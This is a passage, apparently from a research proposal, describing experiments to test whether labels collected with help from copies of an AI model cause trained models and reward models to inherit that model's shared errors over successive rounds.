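The stronger claim is about shared errors, so total error rates would not settle it. To count shared errors, the researchers could keep the original assistants unchanged and have them review the trained models' answers to new questions with known answers. An error by model A would count as shared if A's original copy accepted it, regardless of how A was trained. If the stronger claim is true, A should make more shared errors after training on labels produced with the copy's help than after training on unaided labels.

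Adding a condition with expert-checked labels would show which errors better labels can remove. Goel and colleagues found many errors that remained after training on true labels. Each condition would also need several training runs, because they saw about a tenth of answers change when only the choice of training data changed. For preference labels without an answer key, experts could take their time comparing the final models' outputs, using sources but no help from a model.

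A much cheaper test could isolate the effect of training. Researchers could take comparisons with known right answers and make three sets of labels, each with the same number of errors. In the first set, the errors would fall on comparisons that a copy of the trained model gets wrong. In the second, they would fall on comparisons that an unrelated model gets wrong, and in the third, they would fall at random. Researchers could then train a separate reward model on each set and see which errors it learns to reward. This test would not measure over-reliance, because no people would take part.

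To test inheritance, the researchers would have to run another round, building new assistants from the trained models and using those assistants to help collect new labels. If shared errors became more common with each round in the conditions that used a copy, but not in the others, that would directly support the whole argument.
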